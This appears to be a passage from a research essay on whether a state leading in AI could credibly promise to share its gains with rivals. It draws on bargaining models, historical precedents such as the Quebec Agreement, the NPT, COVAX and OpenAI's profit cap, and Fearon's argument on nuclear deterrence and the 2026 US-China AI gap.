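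However, AI might make the leader so rich that it would hardly notice the cost of sharing. Suppose its annual output grows from $30 trillion to $300 trillion while its rival's stays at $20 trillion (the starting figures are roughly the current outputs of the United States and China). Transferring 5% of the leader's output would raise the rival's income by three-quarters and still leave the leader with $285 trillion, nine and a half times what it has now.

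MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for making a deal early because the first fifth of the gains matters much more to a state than the last fifth, so it prefers a certain 20% to a 20% chance of everything. This also makes the deal easier to keep, because the winner gives up only its last fifth. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, for example, a winner that keeps 80% of the gains still gets 89% of their full value, and the loser gets 45% of that value from the other 20%.

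We can use the same assumption to work out how much a leader would give without a promise. Let w be the weight it puts on its rival's welfare compared with its own. The leader chooses the share x that maximizes √(1 − x) + w√x, which is x = w²/(1 + w²).

| Weight on the rival's welfare | Share the leader gives freely | Yearly transfer if the gains are 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3 |
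| 0.25 | 6% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 150 |

A leader that freely gives 6 out of 100 values its rival's welfare a quarter as much as its own. To give the promised 20 out of kindness alone, it would have to value that welfare half as much as its own, which would be remarkable between adversaries. However, even a leader that valued it only a tenth as much would give 3, or 15% of the rival's present output. Abundance therefore makes a valuable gift quite plausible even from a fairly selfish leader, but the gift may be far smaller than the share that persuaded the rival to stop.

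Whether the leader promises a fixed sum or a percentage also matters. A fixed sum becomes easier to pay as the economy grows, so the laggard can believe the promise more readily, but each year the sum shrinks relative to the leader's wealth. A fixed percentage yields more as the leader gets richer, which also gives the leader more reason to withhold it.

Wealth has not made governments very generous so far. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. They have since become much richer, but most still give less than that. AI might produce enough growth to change this, but a rival would be unwise to assume so.

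### A leader that has not won everything

A leader may also become very powerful and still depend on others. Patell and Guest stress that rivals may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain one, and whether it would use one against them. A laggard that gives each of these a 50% chance and treats them as independent would put the chance of betrayal at 12.5%, well below the 40% it could tolerate in the earlier example. It may also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to last until then. These points are a good reply to the claim that no promise could ever be credible, but they are weaker if the leader's advantage is large and lasting, as the entente's supporters intend.

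Allies could also restrain the leader, which may depend on them for chips, chipmaking machines, bases or money. They could threaten to withhold these if it broke its word. They would surely do so to protect their own share. It is less clear that they would risk a quarrel with the world's most powerful country to protect a common rival's share, since they might receive part of what the rival lost.

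Firms have a different interest because they want foreign customers. A company that earns a great deal in the laggard's market will lobby against cutting that market off, which could keep medicines and ordinary AI services flowing without a treaty. But the company would sell them at whatever price it could get, and it would have no reason to hand over the income the government had promised. The government could also still forbid the sales.

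### Control and leverage

The abundance AI creates would weaken greed as a motive for breaking the promise, but it would not remove the leader's wish for control. AI could multiply the income of both states, but it can't make each of them stronger than the other. The leader might therefore give away medicine but refuse to share an AI model that costs almost nothing to copy, because its rival could use the model to build weapons or catch up.

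Justen uses the term power-sharing for gifts that significantly strengthen the recipient, such as the best AI models or offensive military technology. He thinks China might not give up its most advanced work for anything less, because it would be left with little in return if the United States broke its promise. Greater wealth would not make power-sharing less risky for the leader.

Some ways of sharing AI increase the leader's control. Justen lists several ways to share a model while limiting what the recipient can do with it. The leader could offer a model one to three generations old, monitor its use, filter its answers or restrict its speed. It could also provide the model over a connection that it can cut at any time. A country that ran its hospitals and banks on such a service might be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it.

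This leverage gives the leader a selfish reason to keep the service running, since a threat to cut it off works only while the recipient depends on it. A promise of monitored access may therefore be easier to believe than a promise of money, but it is less attractive to a government that worries about its independence, because the leader can ask for something new each time it renews the service.

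Justen cites the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, as a case of sharing that served the giver. It strengthened alliances, created markets for American goods and stabilised a region that might otherwise have produced new conflicts. The plan shows that a very powerful state can give on a large scale when it sees an advantage. But much of that advantage came from competition with the Soviet Union, and a state that had already defeated its main rival would lack that reason to share. The Soviet Union refused to take part in 1947, partly because it feared American influence, and pressed Poland and Czechoslovakia to refuse as well.

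### When survival is at stake

A commitment works by making betrayal worse than cooperation, so the penalty for betrayal has to match the stakes. In Katzke and Futerman's model, the worst outcome for a state is to be at an adversary's total mercy. They conclude that no realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

One proposal for agreements between two states not to build superintelligence relies on verification. Both states would prefer mutual restraint to a dangerous race, so each mainly needs to see that the other isn't building it. If one cheats, the other can resume its own programme, and both know this in advance.

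Verification can't enforce a promise to share after one side has won. Inspectors could confirm that a payment had not arrived, but the laggard could no longer respond by resuming the race. If the leader believes that sharing its best models could one day put it at its rival's mercy, it will accept almost any penalty to avoid sharing them.

A laggard that accepts a lead-and-share bargain risks its survival even if the leader promises only medicine, because it must first let the leader become dominant. Receiving too little medicine or money does not usually threaten anyone's survival, so if nothing else were at stake, a laggard could accept the risk of being cheated.

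## Have earlier technology leaders kept their promises to share?

No country has had the dominance that supporters of an AI entente envision, so no one has tested a promise to share its benefits. But states and companies that led in other technologies have promised to share them. For each case we can ask what the leader promised, how the balance of power then changed, what the leader delivered and why.

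### Britain and the atomic bomb

British scientists led early research on the atomic bomb, and in October 1941 President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. The British were slow to accept. By mid-1942 the American project had overtaken theirs, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain should bargain with its early work while that work still had value.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. They also agreed to exchange scientific research fully, but to share information about building and running large plants only where it would help finish the bomb quickly. The fourth clause, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), let the American president set the terms for sharing any industrial benefits after the war. Churchill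 disclaimed any interest in them beyond what the president considered "fair and just". A year later, at Hyde Park, the two men made a broader promise that military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

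By September 1945 the United States had the bomb and the factories to make more, and it no longer needed British scientists. Roosevelt had died and Churchill had lost an election. Few American officials had known of the Hyde Park promise, and someone had apparently misfiled the American copy. In November the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy.

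Attlee took this to include help with Britain's own plants, but Truman refused in April 1946. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, includes his letter to Attlee. He wrote that the phrase was very general and that he would not have signed if anyone had told him it covered engineering help. He also thought it would look bad to help build another atomic plant just after the three countries had called for international control. Attlee answered that Britain had assisted the American project "in the confident belief" that the United States would freely share what it learned. Truman's reasons weren't absurd, and Arneson adds that American officials worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. But each side could interpret the promise its own way, and only the United States had the information.

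Congress then turned the refusal into law. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill offered some exchange of scientific information, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The version that Truman signed in August 1946, now known as the McMahon Act, was much stricter. It prohibited exchanges with other nations on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Only a treaty or agreement made after the Act could override it, which excluded the wartime promises.

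Churchill blamed the secrecy of those promises. When he finally read the Quebec Agreement to the House of Commons, he recalled showing it to McMahon in 1952. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament, McMahon replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." McMahon also said in public that nobody had told his committee about the agreements. The secrecy may explain the law, but not Truman's refusal, which came more than three months before he signed the law.

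Britain had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. An interim deal in July 1946 split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. According to Arneson, Washington reopened talks in November 1947 largely to get this ore. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the United States received most of the supply, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed along with Britain's veto over use of the bomb. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, but then shared less than Britain wanted. A few years later, an American policy paper in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* still listed continued uranium supplies among the reasons for telling allies more.

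Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* relaxed U.S. restrictions by allowing the transfer of non-nuclear weapon parts to a country that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The two governments signed a defence agreement that July. The law still did not permit the transfer of complete weapons, as the prime minister explained in Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*. The arrangement has lasted, and IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that the two countries removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment in 2024.

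Britain therefore recovered much of what it had lost only after it had shown that it could build the weapons alone. The promise was also between close allies, neither of which expected to fight the other. A rival could count on less goodwill, and a laggard that had stopped developing advanced AI might never be able to recover as Britain did.

### The Baruch Plan

While Truman was refusing Attlee's request, his government was preparing a much larger offer to the Soviet Union. In June 1946 Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

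Moscow cared most about the order of these steps. The Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the Americans would have the bomb and know where to find Soviet uranium. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, instead proposed banning the bomb first, destroying existing bombs within three months, and working out controls afterwards. Washington distrusted this proposal because it would lose its weapons before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

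The Soviets also objected to Baruch's rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations of 1946, so a promise that the authority would act impartially did not reassure the Soviets. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, while the talks were under way.

The United Nations commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went nowhere without Soviet consent. A better sequence of steps probably would not have saved it. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. Still, his government's stated objections are those we would expect from a laggard facing a commitment problem. The plan had no intermediate step at which the United States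 would give up some of its bombs, and staged concessions by both sides would have met that objection.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most countries eventually accepted a less demanding bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promised to help each other with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty set no date for disarmament and no penalty for failing to disarm.

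Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty received a good deal of nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poorer countries use radiation in medicine and farming, and exporters were willing to sell reactors. But supplier countries tightened their rules after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, especially on enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which can also produce material for bombs. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. India could then buy much of the technology offered to members without having promised to give up nuclear weapons.

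Progress on disarmament was slower and came for other reasons. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and has about 12,000 now. Most of the decline followed agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War, and little of it looks like a response to pressure from countries without the bomb. Those countries gave up a source of leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely instead of making the nuclear powers seek another renewal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

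Even the Anglo-American arrangement is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that seven British members of Parliament asked for a debate in 2024 because they believed extending the arrangement would violate both countries' duties under the NPT. Neither government accepted this argument, and the members could not compel either to accept it.

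Amodei and Aschenbrenner cite American help with peaceful nuclear technology as a precedent. It is a fair precedent for sharing medicines or ordinary AI services, but a weaker one for giving up a military advantage. The NPT also owed much of its success to separate American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan, which could therefore do without the bomb.

### Vaccines during the pandemic

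COVAX was a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly and distribute them fairly among countries. The World Health Organization and its partners, including the vaccine alliance Gavi, set it a target of two billion doses by the end of 2021. Many rich governments joined, contributed money and praised the principle, but they also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, which gave them priority for doses.

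COVAX had delivered a little over 900 million doses by the end of 2021, less than half its target. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, while most people in rich countries were fully vaccinated and many were getting boosters. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in March the Indian government restricted exports because infections were rising at home. COVAX also raised its money too late to compete for the earliest supplies. Many doses that rich countries donated arrived late in the year, some close to their expiry dates.

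The target was set by international agencies and did not bind governments, so no leader broke a treaty. Production problems would have caused delays even if every government had been generous. But governments with access to vaccines put their own voters first when doses were scarce, and shared more readily when they had plenty. By 2022 COVAX had more doses than many countries could use. An AI leader may also be generous once it has more than enough, but if a country has to wait two years for a cure, many people it could have saved will already have died.

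### OpenAI's profit cap

Companies have also promised to share. In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, created a company that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, which existed to benefit humanity.

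By 2025 OpenAI needed far more capital. SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion, could cut its contribution sharply if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, removing the caps on investors' returns and giving all holders ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's board.

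A simplified example shows what changed. Suppose all the capped claims had totaled $1 trillion, with the non-profit receiving only what was left. Suppose also that the new stake is a fixed 26%, ignoring the warrant.

| Total returns | Non-profit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
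| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the new terms, the non-profit does better if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if the company earns the enormous returns the cap was designed for. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a field with many strong competitors. That may be a reasonable view of the market, but it leaves no cap in place if one company does come to dominate.

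OpenAI had made its promise for the public's benefit, but the public could not withhold anything the company needed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage because they supervise charities and could challenge the restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would have given up control, but it dropped that part after talks with the two attorneys general. Their legal power preserved the non-profit's control, but investors used their financial leverage to get the cap on their returns removed.

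### American restraint after 1945

The United States treated its allies much better after 1945 than it had to. It had by far the largest economy and, until 1949, the only atomic bombs. It gave Western Europe large sums in aid, promised to defend its allies, and joined institutions in which they had a say.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order they will accept. To build such an order, the winner limits its own use of power, and in return the weaker states stop resisting and commit to the order. Permanent institutions help make the winner's promise believable because they give the others regular access to its decision-making and make sudden policy changes harder. The winner benefits because it expects its advantage to fade, and rules agreed while it is strong can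 still serve it when it is weaker. An AI leader that expected its lead to be permanent would lack this reason for restraint.

Realist critics reply that the United States kept its promises mainly because of the Soviet threat. They argue that it needed bases, armies and friendly governments in Europe, and would have kept its promises to get them even without any special attachment to institutions. In the inequality for keeping a promise, the allies' cooperation was worth a great deal each year, so even a burdensome promise was worth keeping. Ikenberry's best evidence against this is that NATO, the American alliance with Europe, survived and grew after the threat disappeared in 1991.

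The restraint also had limits. In 1956 Washington used financial pressure to make Britain abandon its invasion of Egypt. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, ending a central commitment of the monetary system, without consulting the allies. The United States was much less restrained in Latin America, where it helped to overthrow governments. The arrangement with allies had survived many changes of president, but in 2025 President Trump, who valued it less, imposed tariffs on most of them and would not rule out force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member.

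### Free access to GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American military satellite network that anyone can use to find their position. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. President Reagan then promised civilian aircraft of all nations free use of GPS once it was ready.

For years the United States kept its promise to share GPS but deliberately degraded the civilian signal. Civilian receivers were accurate only to about 100 metres, while American forces used a better, encrypted signal. President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in 2000, and the Bush administration announced in 2007 that the next generation of satellites would not be able to introduce them. Congress had already written free civilian access into law.

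The United States could cheaply keep its promise of free GPS because receivers only pick up a signal, so another billion users would add nothing to the cost of running the satellites. American airlines, banks and phone companies also rely on that signal, so switching it off worldwide would hurt them too. The US military can still jam it in a particular region during a war. Shared AI would be harder to keep free because every user of a large model takes up computing capacity. The leader could also cut off one country without affecting its own citizens.

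Even this promise did not persuade other powers to depend on the United States. Russia restored its own satellite system, and China and the European Union built theirs, partly so that the United States could not deny them the service. A lead-and-share bargain requires the laggard to stop competing, but these powers accepted the benefit and kept competing.

### What separates the kept promises

Baruch's offer never took effect, so we don't know whether the United States would have kept it. The other promises differ mainly in what the leader would have lost by breaking them.

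| Promise | Result | What a breach would have cost the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic research with Britain | Broken in 1946, partly restored in 1958 | Some uranium and goodwill |
| Nuclear technology and disarmament | Kept in part | Little, unless many members left the treaty |
| COVAX | Less than half the target in 2021 | Reputation |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Removed in 2025 | Possible action by two states |
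| American restraint towards allies | Largely kept | Allies' help against the Soviet Union |
| Free civilian GPS | Kept | Harm to its own economy |

The leaders in the last two rows had selfish reasons to keep their promises, and those reasons lasted for decades. Solemn wording made much less difference, since the Hyde Park promise was clearer than most and had hardly any effect. Legislation helped with GPS, but a legislature can also forbid sharing, as Congress did with the McMahon Act. Leaders were more willing to share things that did not strengthen a competitor, so Britain could get basic science but not a plutonium plant design.

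These are a few well-known cases, and a different selection could point the other way. If we count two of the six promises that took effect as largely kept, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 78%, even if the six were a random sample. They were not chosen at random, and they are not independent, because most involve the United States and two involve nuclear technology. One could also reasonably count the NPT as kept, or American restraint as broken.

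None of the leaders had a lasting decisive advantage. The nearest example is the American nuclear monopoly, which ended after four years. During that time the United States refused to share the bomb even with Britain, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building one, although some Americans urged this. That fits the view that a promise to leave a rival alone is easier to keep than a promise to share. But the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in the middle of 1948 and the Soviet army was very large, so a war would have caused heavy losses on both sides. A leader that could disarm its rival with few losses would face a different choice.

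## Would an AI lead shift power enough to create the problem?

In the theory, a laggard has a reason to fight early only if waiting would greatly improve the leader's chance of winning a war, and better AI might not do so. One country's models could stay ahead of another's for decades, as its aircraft engines might, without either country being able to conquer the other. To create the commitment problem, an AI lead has to enable the leader to defeat a rival that resists, and rivals with nuclear weapons are the hardest to defeat.

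### The case for a large shift

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military superiority that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

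Nuclear states protect many of their weapons by hiding them in submarines or on launchers that move by road. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could find these submarines and launchers, and that better missile defences could stop a rival from striking back. Suppose the leader could do both, and its rival had 600 warheads, roughly China's arsenal. A first strike that destroyed 90% of them would leave 60, and defences that stopped 90% of those would let six through. Losing six cities would still be a catastrophe for the leader, but a reckless government might take that risk, and the rival couldn't be sure that it wouldn't.

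The leader's economy might also outgrow everyone else's. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI turns capital into labour, so a country could add workers by buying chips instead of waiting for its population to grow. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first is more than eight times as large after ten years. It could then outspend its rival on every kind of weapon. Superintelligence would also speed up all military research, so the most worrying weapons may be ones that people can't imagine today.

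Delaney puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50%. He has in mind a leader that outgrows the world, invents wonder weapons, or undermines rivals' ability to retaliate, any one of which would be enough. His figure and his reader's estimate of less than 10% are both personal judgements, and neither is derived from a model. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what Washington would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. The testimony draws on his work with Joel Predd, and their five problems include sudden wonder weapons and a broader shift in the balance of power. They present these as dangers to prepare for, without saying how likely they are.

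### Fearon's reply

Fearon, whose inequality implies that a large shift in power is dangerous, doubts that AI would produce one between nuclear powers. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He uses "AGI" to cover everything from present models to superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

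Fearon first objects to the way people argue about superintelligence. Whenever someone proposes a defence, someone else can imagine an AI clever enough to get round it, so the discussion never ends. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't break the laws of physics, and it couldn't predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by tossing coins in a private room, at least until the order goes out.

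To cancel the effects of nuclear weapons, a leader would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Fearon stresses that this takes thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying them all is only 13%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.97% chance against each one. The attempts may not be independent, since one breakthrough in detection could expose a whole submarine fleet, but one hidden software fault could spoil the whole attack.

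The defender can make the task harder at little cost. It can build decoys, and Fearon cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. The defender can also disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. Even if a cyberattack got through, Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

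Fearon thinks perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and states can deliver warheads by other means. Smugglers bring in large quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, so a desperate state might manage to bring in small nuclear devices. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon also notes that if the oceans did become transparent, countries could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy hunters couldn't reach them.

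Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of generals or political leaders. He has no answer to that, but he considers it fanciful. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against today's forces. He expects the threatened state to strengthen its forces in response, which would be expensive and might be dangerous in a crisis.

### The nuclear floor

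Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons existed, a state like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now the United States can't safely invade North Korea and has had little success in pressing it to give up its bombs. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side may win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

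The North Korean example is weaker evidence than it looks. The country tested its first bomb in 2006, but nobody had invaded it in the half-century before that either. It already had an alliance with China and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. Nuclear weapons have surely made it safer, but we can't tell from this case by how much.

In the bargaining model, Fearon's claim means that nuclear weapons keep p₂, the leader's later chance of winning, close to p₁, its chance today. They set a minimum on what the laggard can secure for itself. The table shows how much this matters in the running example, with even odds today, a prize worth 10, and a war that costs each state 1. Attacking now is worth 4 to the laggard in every row.

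| Leader's later chance of winning | Laggard waits, leader dictates later terms | Laggard waits, leader concedes all it credibly can | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.15 | 5.95 | Peace |
| 65% | 3.25 | 5.05 | War only if the leader dictates |
| 75% | 2.35 | 4.15 | War only if the leader dictates |
| 95% | 1 | 2.35 | War under any terms |

If Fearon is right, a well-armed nuclear laggard stays in the top row, and any war it fought would be far more destructive than the one in the table. Peace would then depend much less on a promise to share. But the floor protects the laggard's territory and government, not its share of the income from AI.

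Most countries have no such floor, because only nine have nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on an American promise to defend them, so if the United States were the dominant AI power, their protector would also be the country they needed protection from. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria don't have even that promise. Fearon agrees that AI could make armies much better at taking territory from states without nuclear weapons. Such states could hardly stop a leader by force, so the commitment problem would usually leave them with poor terms rather than lead to war. Some might try to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also protect some states less securely than others. Britain, for instance, normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten it more than it would threaten Russia.

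### Ways around the floor

A leader might gain considerable power over a nuclear rival without threatening to invade it. Cyber operations are the most immediate possibility. Fearon concedes that a state that could disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

Tests in 2026 showed an American lead in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, compares Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, with the best American ones. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the strongest American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in a browser engine, the American models gained full control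 over the target program in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. But the simulated company had no defenders, and the testers gave the models a way in. Breaking into a disconnected nuclear command system would be a very different task. Attacks on banks and power grids are easier to imagine, and a government might hesitate to answer them with nuclear threats, especially if it couldn't prove who was responsible.

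Economic dependence is a bigger gap in Fearon's argument. He is probably right that even enormous growth would not let a leader conquer a nuclear state. But a leader that supplied most of the world's AI would still have great bargaining power, like Iraq in his earlier example of Saudi oil. The laggard could refuse the service and keep its independence, but it would fall further behind. North Korea, for example, is secure, but the average South Korean earns about thirty times as much as the average North Korean. Security alone would be little comfort to a country hoping for a share of the gains from AI.

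Subversion is perhaps the hardest case for Fearon's argument, because nuclear weapons don't protect a government from its own people. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. AI-assisted propaganda is among Fearon's main worries, though he expects it to spread distrust and division rather than win populations over to one view. Division might be enough for the leader, since a divided rival is easier to bargain with. But anyone can use these tools, and an open society may be more exposed to them than a one-party state that controls its media, so subversion could weaken the leader as much as its rival.

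### How large was the lead in 2026?

American models led Chinese ones throughout the year on most broad measures, but estimates of the gap ranged from almost nothing to about eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023 and never by less than four.

Other measures made the race look nearly level. Stanford University's AI Index said that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure of around 3% in October. Small gaps can mislead when scores are near the top of the scale. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 94%, the second makes twice as many mistakes.

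The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. In May, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI is part of the American government, but it picked its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained for, so its estimate deserves more weight.

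Kimi K3 made America's AI lead look smaller in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the top American models at some coding tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a more careful analysis, put Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch's index. It distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level from how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's current level. If past trends hold, Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

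Later estimates were close to the long-run average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that it could grow to nine months. The lead was therefore about half a year, well short of the one to two years that Anthropic calls for in its policy paper.

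A six-month lead in AI could come to matter a great deal. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a country six months ahead would have AI that can complete tasks nearly three times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. The number of chips also matters because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power.

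Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would bring military dominance. They suggest that a country might have to be many generations of AI ahead, and that such a lead would be hard to keep. Each advance may cost more than the last, while rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they couldn't follow American ones so closely. The leader can therefore widen the gap somewhat by keeping its models to itself. These figures don't measure the chance of winning a war, though, and turning a better model into better weapons would still take factories, training and time.

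### Belief in a coming advantage

A laggard has to act on its expectations, which may be wrong. In another chapter of the volume that includes Fearon's, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close the technology really is. A government may attack first if it thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike will never work.

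In the bargaining model, even a small chance of a large shift in power can give the laggard reason to attack. Suppose the laggard thinks the leader's chance of winning a later war will probably be 55%, as Fearon's argument implies, but might be 95%. If war costs the laggard 1 and the leader will dictate the later terms, a 5% chance of the worse outcome is enough to make attacking now better. If war costs 3, that chance must be 26%. If war costs 4 or more, a full-scale attack isn't worthwhile whatever the laggard believes about the future. A war between nuclear powers would almost certainly cost more than that, but sabotage might cost much less.

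Chinese leaders may not see an American lead in AI as a serious threat. Mueller notes that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, or might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. One of Delaney's readers thinks that even superintelligence would look to other governments like a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses would grow too gradually to cause alarm. Reports that China has nearly caught up would also make waiting look safer.

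But American advocates of an AI lead give Beijing reasons to worry. Chinese officials can read Aschenbrenner's prediction that such a lead could disarm a nuclear power, and they cannot test whether Fearon is right before they have to decide.

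## When would it be rational for a laggard to attack a rival's AI programme?

A laggard that expects the worst from a rival's lead may still do better not to attack. A war in Fearon's model settles the dispute permanently, but an attack on an AI programme would usually only delay it, because the leader could replace the data centres or models it lost. The laggard therefore has to weigh the value of a delay against the risks of attacking.

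### What a delay is worth

Suppose the leader will take everything from next year onward unless the laggard attacks, and an attack would preserve today's even split for as long as it delays the leader. With δ = 0.9, as before, a one-year delay is worth 0.9 years of the laggard's present income, a two-year delay 1.7 years, a five-year delay 3.7 years, and stopping the leader forever 9 years.

But the attack may fail, or the leader may never have been close to dominance. Let q be the chance that the attack works, π the chance that the leader really is about to become dominant, B the value of the delay, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking pays only if

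πqB > C

If the laggard puts both q and π at 50%, a two-year delay is worth about five months' income to it (0.43 years). A war between nuclear powers would cost it far more, so on these numbers an attack is rational only if the laggard can keep it small or hide it.

The laggard can also wait for better evidence that the leader is close, which raises π, but by then the leader may be able to defend its programme, which lowers q.

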